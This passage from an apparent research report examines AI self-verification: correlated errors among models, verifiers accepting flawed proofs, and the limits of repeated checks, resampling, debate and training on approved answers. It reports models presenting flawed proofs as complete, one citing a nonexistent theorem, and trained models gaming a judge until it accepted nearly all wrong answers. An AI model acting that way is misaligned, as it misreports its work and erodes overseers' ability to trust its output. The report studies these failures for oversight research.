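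Because this was a selection task, the result doesn't show whether the model would have rejected all eight solutions on the 45% of problems where none was right. It also doesn't show how often the model would approve a wrong solution seen alone.

Jain also tried other verifiers. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points. With 86 problems, these differences amount to three problems gained and two lost, too few to be strong evidence.

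### Are different models' errors converging?

If strong models make errors that are harder to catch, it also matters whether different models share them, because a verifier from another developer can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even after adjusting for whether they shared a developer. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, while sharing a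 developer added about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points and sharing a developer added 7.

Models from different developers may also be less independent than they look. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

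Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy more directly. Their similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would be expected to agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The measure uses the probabilities a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice, so it also reflects the model's confidence. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

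They then had nine models judge answers from 39 models. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

Neither measure shows why models make the same errors. As models improve, they stop making mistakes on easy questions, and their remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong option. Agreement on errors would then rise even between models trained separately. A wrong answer key also raises measured agreement, because every model that chooses the right answer is marked wrong for the same choice.

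*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar overlap in errors among newer models when they judged pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a test of such judgments, frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones but shared more of their remaining errors. On a second test, most of their accuracy advantage disappeared, but the GPT, Claude and Grok judges still shared more errors than the open-weight judges did, so higher accuracy can't fully explain the overlap.

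A group of models can correct fewer errors when its members tend to make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models all failed on the same roughly 3% of questions in each of two test sets. That is far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, but the finding is based on only 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other.

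Whether two models make similar errors may depend more on their capability than on who developed them. In a small experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that frontier judges and open-weight judges each shared more errors within their own group than with the other group.

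Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. But Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues include those the second model answered correctly. Suppose Llama was wrong on 30% of the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, and gave Qwen's answer in 60% of those cases. The overlap would be 18%, and requiring Llama to repeat the answer in every sample would lower it further. A stronger model can therefore avoid most of a weaker model's errors and still tend to give the same wrong answer when both fail.

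## What happens when models check their own proofs in olympiad and research mathematics?

A program can grade a competition problem with a whole-number answer by comparing that answer with the correct one. This doesn't work for proofs, because every attempt to prove a statement ends with that statement, even if the attempt fails. A verifier therefore has to judge the argument itself.

Suppose the task is to prove that n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 12 for every whole number n, and a model writes:

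1. The expression equals n times (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. A product of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6, so the whole expression is too.
3. One of n and n − 1 is even, so the expression is also divisible by 2.
4. Since 2 × 6 = 12, the expression is divisible by 12.

The statement is true, and so are the first three steps. But step 4 doesn't follow, because 18 is divisible by both 2 and 6 but not by 12. A valid proof shows divisibility by 3 and by 4. A verifier that tried a few values of n would find nothing wrong, since the conclusion holds for all of them.

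One unsound step invalidates a proof, so a long proof has more chances to fail. If each of 20 steps independently has a 97% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is only 54%.

People usually make the final judgment on whether a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind obtained official certification for its proofs. But experts are few and grading is slow, so developers often have a model check the proofs first and show people only the ones it approves.

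### Labels for every step

*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, measures how well models check proofs. The researchers took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in separate steps, without web search or code. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total.

A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled each step as right or wrong. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, used a theorem without meeting its conditions, or depended on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right. Going by the published rates, 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of those in its 72 attempts.

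The verifier received the problem and the steps, explained its reasoning, and gave a yes or no for each step. A solution counts as accepted only if the verifier accepts every step. The table shows five of the 29 verifiers in the study. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Right solutions accepted | Faulty solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that are right |
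|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 86% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 81% | 9% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 98% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 98% | 80% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 98% | 84% | 24% |

People graded every candidate solution, including the ones the verifiers rejected, so these are actual false acceptance rates. They combine solutions from all three generators, so they measure checking in general more than self-verification.

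Approving all 200 solutions would have given a precision of 21%. GPT-5's checks raised precision to 78%, while Llama's raised it by only 3 points. The weaker verifiers approved almost every correct solution because they approved almost every solution, right or wrong.

A verifier needs to flag only one step to reject a solution, so the rates for solutions are lower than those for steps. It can also reject a faulty solution for the wrong reason. When the researchers asked directly for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it correctly in 63% of the faulty solutions, Gemini in 53% and Claude in 26%.

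Many of the missed faults were gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. ByteDance's open-weight model Seed-OSS 36B missed both gaps. Like the missing negative root in the earlier example, these errors are hard to see because the written calculations can all be correct.

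Longer reasoning helped the verifiers label steps as right or wrong. The researchers scored them by the harmonic mean of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. For gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved this score from 60 to 71. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks barely changed the low-effort score.

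### Authorship and the quality of the errors

The researchers also compared how the three generators judged their own solutions and each other's. Gemini and GPT-5 each caught the smallest share of wrong steps when checking Gemini's solutions, so authorship can't fully explain why Gemini did worst on its own work.

The results for Claude also go against the idea that models simply prefer their own errors. All three verifiers caught Claude's errors most easily, so Claude was better at catching its own errors than those of the two stronger models. This agrees with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that weaker generators make errors that are easier to reject.

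Signs that verifiers favour their own text are clearer for correct steps. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted correct steps more often in its own solutions than in other models', though its rates varied less. As with the medical models, this pattern doesn't prove that a verifier favours its own text.

### More steps verified than solved

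More encouragingly, *Hard2Verify* found that, for nearly all problems, a model's later verdicts on its own steps agreed with the annotators more often than the steps themselves were right. The researchers concluded that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. If a verifier approves every step, its verdicts are right exactly as often as the steps are, so the two shares are equal. Let s be the share of steps that are right, and let T and F be the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong steps. Then

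share of correct verdicts − s = (1 − s)(1 − F) − s(1 − T)

The first term on the right-hand side represents the wrong steps the verifier rejects, and the second represents the correct steps it rejects. A verifier gives a net benefit whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

Suppose half the steps are right, and a verifier accepts 97.5% of right steps and 56% of wrong ones, which are Claude's overall rates. About 71% of its verdicts would be correct, 21 points more than the share of right steps, even though it would approve more than half of the errors. The result shows that the models' verdicts on their own proofs carry information. But the weaker verifiers in the same study accepted nearly every step, so the result gives little support for using a much weaker model to check a strong one.

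### Assessment in the same reply or in a separate call

The self-checks in *Hard2Verify* took place in a new context. In November 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reported that when DeepSeekMath-V2, its model for writing proofs, had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if a dedicated verifier could easily find flaws in it. The verifier had different training as well as a separate prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate prompt contributes. The paper's finding is also a general observation rather than a false acceptance rate.

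*Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of proof search by groups of models, describes a case where a separate model call did catch the error. A prover running on Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a problem solved, with 3/5 as the best possible value of a constant, and claimed that a known limit of 2/3 could be improved. Both claims were wrong. The system then sent the proof to three verifiers, based on Gemini, GPT and Claude. The Gemini verifier found fatal flaws, and the GPT verifier also rejected the proof.

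The Claude verifier never judged the proof because its call failed. The system recorded the failure as a rejection, so the stored result looked like three independent rejections. Recording errors as rejections is a safe default for keeping out false proofs, but it distorts measurements. If a verifier accepts 60% of the faulty proofs it checks and a fifth of its calls fail, the recorded false acceptance rate will be 48%.

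### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Research problems are a harder test because there may be no known proof to consult. Thomas Bloom has collected hundreds of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures in an online database. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems still marked as open in December 2025, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

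Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, includes a verifier that judges proofs in ordinary language. This verifier checked the responses first, rather than a person or a formal proof checker. Mathematicians examined only the responses that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Of those, responses that people could clearly grade | 200 |
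| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 gradable responses, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Thus 31.5% of these accepted answers were technically correct, and 6.5% were correct and also addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. Most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not experts in the relevant fields, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their judgments noisier.

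The 68.5% figure is the share that were flawed, not the false acceptance rate. Calculating that rate would also require the number of wrong proofs among the 488 responses that didn't pass, and nobody graded those.

The counts give a lower limit on the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepted. If all 488 rejected answers contained wrong proofs, the agent produced 625 clearly wrong proofs and the verifier accepted 137 of them, or 22%. If only half of the 488 did, because the rest were right or contained no proof, the rate would be 36%. For open research problems, most of the rejected proofs probably were wrong, so the rate was probably closer to 22%. If so, the verifier rejected most of the false proofs, but two out of three of the proofs it accepted were still false because correct proofs were so rare to begin with.

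The 50 technically correct but meaningless responses show a different weakness, which is answering the wrong question. Aletheia had not received the definitions listed on Bloom's site, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the database or Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem. For Problem 75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial question, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had intended a different one. A verifier that reads the same wording can approve such answers because every step is valid.

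Eight of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the other five was substantial enough for a research paper. The people involved spent longer searching the literature than checking the proofs.

### The first round of First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) is a test of ten questions that a group of mathematicians drew from their own research. They knew the answers but hadn't published them, and in February 2026 they released the questions along with encrypted answers. Anyone could try the problems, and the organisers didn't grade the results.

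OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems and published its attempts on 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. It had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

This false acceptance involved OpenAI's staff as well as its models. The staff passed proofs back and forth between the internal model and ChatGPT for verification, asked for clarifications after hearing from experts, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. It is unclear from the published account whether ChatGPT or the staff first approved the faulty proof, because the account doesn't separate their verdicts.

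*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted judged Google DeepMind's Aletheia to have solved six of the ten problems, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. The team behind Aletheia arranged the evaluation with help from other experts within Google, and Feng and colleagues call it a limited study.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test of a separate checking agent on Aletheia's two proofs for problem 7, one invalid and one valid. The agent rejected the invalid proof in nine out of ten runs. In the remaining run, it marked the flawed step as valid at the outset without examining it carefully. It failed to validate the valid proof in three runs. That proof relies on a convention that specialists in the area take for granted but that doesn't hold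 in general. Strict checking can therefore reject a good proof for leaving out something its intended readers know.

The ten runs give an acceptance rate of 10% for one false proof. In the earlier notation, this estimates f(x) for a single x, and it is weak evidence about the average of f over the false proofs a model tends to write.

### What referees found in the second round

The organisers ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times. Two or three expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

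The table counts the editorial decisions. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 |

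Across the four systems, 17 of 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil produced only nine solutions because API errors prevented it from answering problem 6. Timeouts appear to have corrupted parts of the Momus run, so its nine rejections are a poor measure of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability.

At least five of the 22 failed solutions included an admission that the proof was incomplete, so not every failure was a false claim of success. One of the five then continued largely as if the proof were complete. All five came from the harnesses. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had little opportunity to make such an admission, because its prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Five of its ten solutions failed.

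The experiment shows how often a submitted proof was wrong, but those five don't yield a false acceptance rate because the model had no separate verdict in which it could reject its own work. If returning a proof counts as approving it, the rate is 100% by construction, since the model returned a proof for every problem.

Abouzaid and colleagues found from the referees' reports that the final solutions tended to work through routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

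ChatGPT's solution to problem 4, in geometry, cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such result. The rest of the proof followed easily from the theorem. A verifier that accepted the theorem would have found nothing else to object to. To reject it, the verifier would have had to look up the paper or recognise that the supposed theorem was as hard to prove as the problem itself.

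The error in its solution to problem 5, on random processes, was much harder to spot. The problem was to show that a certain equation has at most one invariant distribution, one that stays the same over time. The model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. In the solution, the model had called this the key point. According to the referees' summary, a non-expert would have had difficulty finding the error, and the model presented the solution as complete and unconditional.

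ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem was correct and used a different method from the human one. Both systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the failure doesn't mean the model couldn't produce a valid proof. On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT alone solved four. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a cost of about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single prompt. ProofCouncil also made many more model calls and used some other models, so the two extra solutions can't be credited to better checking alone.

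### Published results with formal proofs

Some newer results come with a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a small, fixed program verify each logical step. That program is neither a language model nor a person, so it doesn't miss errors for the same reasons the model does. But it can still verify a proof of the wrong statement, as the misstated Erdős problems show.

A formal proof can come before the readable one. Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 728, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how its author then used ChatGPT to extract a version that people could read. When the formal proof comes first, its validity doesn't depend on a language model's informal verdict.

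In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The paper describes each as solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI released Lean proofs with the results but didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

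*OEIS Open* (2026) notes that reports of this kind generally leave out the full set of problems attempted. Without it, readers can't calculate the success rate or how often the model accepted a false proof. If a model had declared 40 other problems solved and Lean had then rejected those proofs, the ten published successes would look the same. Formal checking could make false acceptance unusually easy to measure, but only if developers also publish whether the model had judged the failed proofs correct.

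## What happens when a model's approvals are reused?

Besides using a model's verdict to keep or discard an answer, developers often ask for several verdicts before they trust an answer, sample new answers until one passes, return the verdict to the generator as feedback, or train a model on the approved answers. How well these methods work depends on whether the judging model is equally likely to accept any wrong answer or keeps accepting the same ones.

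### Checking the same answer several times

Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong answers, and a developer keeps an answer only if it passes five checks. If every wrong answer had a 50% chance of passing each check, 3.1% (0.5⁵) would pass all five.

But in Han's model, introduced earlier, each wrong answer has its own chance α of being accepted. It passes k otherwise independent checks with probability αᵏ, and the share of all wrong answers that pass is

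E[αᵏ]

For two or more checks, this is larger than (E[α])ᵏ whenever α varies from one answer to the next.

Han works out the case where α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters u and v,

E[αᵏ] = u/(u + v) × (u + 1)/(u + v + 1) × … × (u + k − 1)/(u + v + k − 1)

If u and v are both ½, the average α is still one half, but most values lie near 0 or 1. The verifier then catches some errors nearly every time and others hardly ever. The share that passes five checks is

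½ × ¾ × ⅚ × ⅞ × 9/10 = 24.6%

Each factor is the share of the remaining wrong answers that pass the next check. The verifier accepts 50% of wrong answers on the first check, 75% of those remaining on the second and 90% on the fifth. The share rises because the remaining errors are the ones the verifier is worst at catching.

| Checks passed | Share of wrong answers, same α for all | Share of wrong answers, α spread as Beta(½, ½) |
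|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | practically none | 5.6% |

With the same α for all wrong answers, the share falls exponentially, halving with each further check. In the last column, it falls polynomially and, for large k, is proportional to 1/kᵛ, here 1/√k, so a developer has to quadruple the number of checks to halve it. The exponent v is smaller when more wrong answers have an α close to 1.

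If the verifier accepts some wrong answers every time (α is exactly 1), repeating the check won't remove them. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the verifier always accepts all of those and the same tenth of the wrong ones. Precision then can't rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

Repeated checks also remove right answers. In another of Han's examples, half of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Precision is 69% after one check and 79% after five, but falls to 62% after 20. In this example, a few wrong answers pass nearly every time but hardly any right ones do, so those few wrong answers make up a growing share of what is left.

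This is only a model. To apply it, a developer has to estimate the distribution of α from the generator's own errors, because a verifier may catch other errors very well but miss these. The floor is much harder to estimate than the overall spread of α. In Han's simulations, errors with an α of 1 looked almost the same as errors with an α of 0.97 after five verdicts each, but the difference was clear after 50.

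At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so repeating a check usually produces the same verdict. Jin and colleagues had their medical models check each answer nine times at this setting on two datasets and took the majority verdict. The models accepted 76% of wrong answers, similar to the rates with a single check (73% and 76% on the two datasets). The comparison is rough because the nine-vote figure covers only the cases in which every method they compared returned a verdict.

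### When the checks vote

A majority rule rejects fewer right answers than a rule that requires every check to pass. But with enough votes, it accepts every wrong answer whose α is above one half, so it can make a lenient verifier more lenient.

Suppose 60% of the wrong answers each have a 70% chance of passing a check by the verifier, and the other 40% each have a 10% chance. A single check accepts 46% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%. If every right answer has a 90% chance of passing each check, the majority vote raises the acceptance of right answers from 90% to 100%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) falls from 66% to 62.5%.

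Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general condition. Write T₁ and F₁ for the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers with one check, and Tₖ and Fₖ for the rates with a majority of k. Extra checks lower the precision of the accepted answers to a question if

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In the example, the left side is 1.30 and the right side is 1.11. Iyengar found that language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and voting preserves errors of this kind.

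A simulation in *VStress* (2026) kept the error rate of a single check at 35% and varied only how the errors depended on one another. Five votes raised balanced accuracy by 11 points when the errors were independent and by 5 points when they came partly from a shared prompt. When the errors were strongly aligned, five votes did slightly worse than one.

### Sampling until the verifier accepts

On each attempt in rejection sampling, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability aT, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − a)F, and otherwise rejects the answer. A rejection only restarts the process, so it doesn't change the odds of accepting a right answer rather than a wrong one. The answer that finally passes is therefore right with probability equal to the precision of accepted answers.

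More attempts only make it likelier that something passes. Let s be the chance that a single attempt does, aT + (1 − a)F. According to Iyengar's formula, the chance of ending with a right answer after at most N attempts is

precision × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

On trivia, Gemma accepts 98% of correct answers (T = 0.98) and 68% of wrong ones (F = 0.68). If the generator gets a question right 10% of the time, Gemma accepts 71% of its attempts (s = 0.71), and 14% of the accepted answers are correct. Sampling until an answer is accepted can't raise accuracy above that 14%, and two attempts already reach 92% of this limit. The process stops after 1.4 attempts on average, so with a verifier this lenient, most of a large sampling budget goes unused.

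The limit applies to each question separately, so over a mixed set of questions resampling helps less than the overall precision suggests. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half, and the verifier accepts all right answers and half of the wrong ones. With one attempt per question, accuracy is 45%, and 62% of the accepted answers are right. If the model instead retries each question until the verifier accepts an answer, it ends up right on 95% of the first half and none of the second, or 47% overall. Most of the 17-point gain from a single check came from leaving questions in the second half unanswered, and with resampling the verifier eventually accepts a false answer to each of them.

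(This doesn't conflict with the correlation that Lu and colleagues found between verifier gain and the real gain from resampling, because two quantities can rise and fall together without being equal.)

Difficulty varies this much in practice. Iyengar used published samples from Llama 3 8B on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model's average success rate was 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

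Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early statement of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their verifiers were unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They took programs that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. A larger share of the passing programs were wrong when they came from weaker models. Several models would be less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one.

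The finding is compatible with the evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to reject, because the studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that were wrong, which can be higher for a weaker model simply because it writes fewer correct programs. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, on three sets of programming problems, and found that it rose with the generator's ability.

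Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1, charged a cost C for a wrong one that passed, and counted zero if nothing passed. Returning a program is worthwhile on average only if

precision > C / (1 + C)

so a cost of 4 requires a precision of 80%. The problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the harder ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. For this reason, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was often below ten, even though the calculation treated the attempts as free. When wrong programs cost more than right ones were worth, the best number for some weak models was zero.

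A later study, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a related limit in searches that use a trained verifier to score partial solutions and select which ones to continue. These searches beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as the number grew. The study attributes this to the verifiers' mistakes. The verifiers were separate models trained for scoring, so the study didn't test self-verification.

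### Correction loops

In a correction loop, the generator receives the verdict and answers again. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five turns, starting from the medical models' original answers. At each turn, the model checked the current answer in a new context. The generator's next prompt contained the question, the previous answer, the verdict and the verifier's explanation.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. In a different sample of errors, the same models corrected about 8% by answering again without seeing their first answer, so the feedback doesn't seem to have helped them find better answers.

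Over 6,000 runs, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The loop corrected a few wrong answers, so it must have changed a larger number of right answers to wrong ones. The published figures imply that it did this to between 8% and 15% of the initially right answers.

False acceptance can't directly cause those losses, because only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. In a separate run on two of the datasets, accuracy fell by 17.2 points for Qwen3-VL, which had rejected about 30% of its right answers in the single-check test. Accuracy changed by only 0.3 points for HuatuoGPT-Vision, which accepts almost every answer. The likely effect in a loop is that false rejections overturn right answers and false acceptances leave wrong ones in place.

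The wording of the feedback may also contribute. The published prompt instructs the generator to reconsider and "provide a corrected answer" whatever the verdict. A model told that its answer is correct and then told to correct it might well change a right answer.

Of the runs that began with a wrong answer, 87.7% received at least one false acceptance within the five turns. More turns can only raise this figure, even if the verifier never changes. In the Beta(½, ½) example, the verifier accepts 50% of wrong answers at the first check and 75% at least once in five checks. A loop that stops at the first approval is therefore more lenient than a single check, while a rule that requires five approvals is stricter.

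Jin and colleagues repeated the loop with a stricter checking procedure. The share with at least one false acceptance fell to 42.7%, and accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began. With better verdicts, the loop no longer lowered accuracy, but it still corrected few errors on balance.

### Votes and debates among copies

Several copies of a model can also answer a question separately and vote. The copies draw their answers from the same probabilities, so as more copies vote, the result settles on the model's most probable answer.

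Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote among 11 copies is right 75% of the time. On a question where the model is right 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 25% of the time. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting leaves overall accuracy at 50%, though it makes the model's answers more consistent on every question.

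On the MATH problems, Iyengar found that the accuracy of a majority vote among samples from Llama 3 8B levelled off at about 43%, compared with 27% for a single attempt. With enough samples, at least one answer was right on 98% of the problems, but the vote missed it whenever a wrong answer was more common.

In a debate, the copies see one another's answers and can change their own. A minority with the right answer could persuade the others, but a copy could also give up a right answer because the others disagree. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026), a single-author preprint, studies this risk, mainly using four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

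In the basic experiment, a model answers a question, reads how many of its peers chose a different option, and answers again. A change is harmful if the first answer was right and beneficial if it was wrong. A filter that blocked only harmful changes would have to detect whether the first answer was right, which is the original problem of self-verification. Across six model families, the best available signals of whether the first answer was right had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. Hu altered the models' activations along a direction associated with being right. This affected how often the models changed their answers, but harmful and beneficial changes rose or fell together.

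Hu then let groups of 6 to 24 agents revise their answers until a consensus formed. On TruthfulQA, groups reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most agents began with the right answer, and 0% to 32% of the time when most began wrong, depending on the run. On ARC-Challenge, those ranges were 94% to 100% and 0% to 36%. Larger groups did no better. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71% to 77%.

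On most questions where the group began mostly wrong, a simple vote at the start would also have been wrong. These results therefore show that discussion failed to correct the group, but not that it made its answers worse. In Hu's calculations, the tipping point comes when 36% to 39% of the agents are right. With four options, that minority can still be the largest group.

The basic experiment also gives the models only a tally. Agents that could point to the faulty step in an argument might do better, especially when a fault is easy to confirm once found. Copies of one model are at a particular disadvantage because they are more likely to be unanimous when they are wrong. In Hu's tests, models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the panel was unanimously wrong as when it was divided.

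### Training on approved answers

Developers also use verifiers to choose training examples. The model writes several solutions, a verifier approves some, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those. If the verifier approves a wrong solution, training makes similar errors more likely in future.

A simple calculation shows how this differs from filtering. Suppose that after each round of training, the model produces every answer in proportion to how often it was produced and approved in the previous round:

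new share of an answer = old share × its chance of acceptance / total share accepted

Say a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a common wrong answer 38% of the time and a rare wrong answer 2% of the time. The verifier accepts the right answer 90% of the time, the common wrong answer 70% of the time and the rare wrong answer 98% of the time.

| Rounds of training | Right answer | Common wrong answer | Rare wrong answer |
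|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 5% | 7% |
| 40 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 80 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

Accuracy rises at first because the verifier is more likely to accept the right answer than the common error. But it is most likely to accept the rare error, so training keeps increasing that error's share relative to the right answer. If training against the same verifier continues long enough, the rare error becomes the model's usual answer. The verifier would almost never do harm if it were only used to filter answers, because without this training the model hardly ever makes that error.

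Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed something similar with real models, though usually without the initial improvement. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and a separate judge scored them without seeing the reference answer. Training then raised the probability of the solutions that scored above the average of the eight. The reward did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and the judge did not change during training.

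For 200 other problems, the table shows accuracy before training and after 150 steps, along with the share of answers the judge accepted.

| Source of the reward | Model trained | Accuracy | Answers accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
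| Reference answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

The second row comes closest to a model training on its own approvals, because the judge and the trained model are two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 18 points, and by late in training the judge accepted nearly every answer, including 98% of the wrong ones.

Most of these wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions, not strings of odd symbols that happened to trigger approval. For example, even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly derived the three numbers of pictures to add, 5, 8 and 28, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41.

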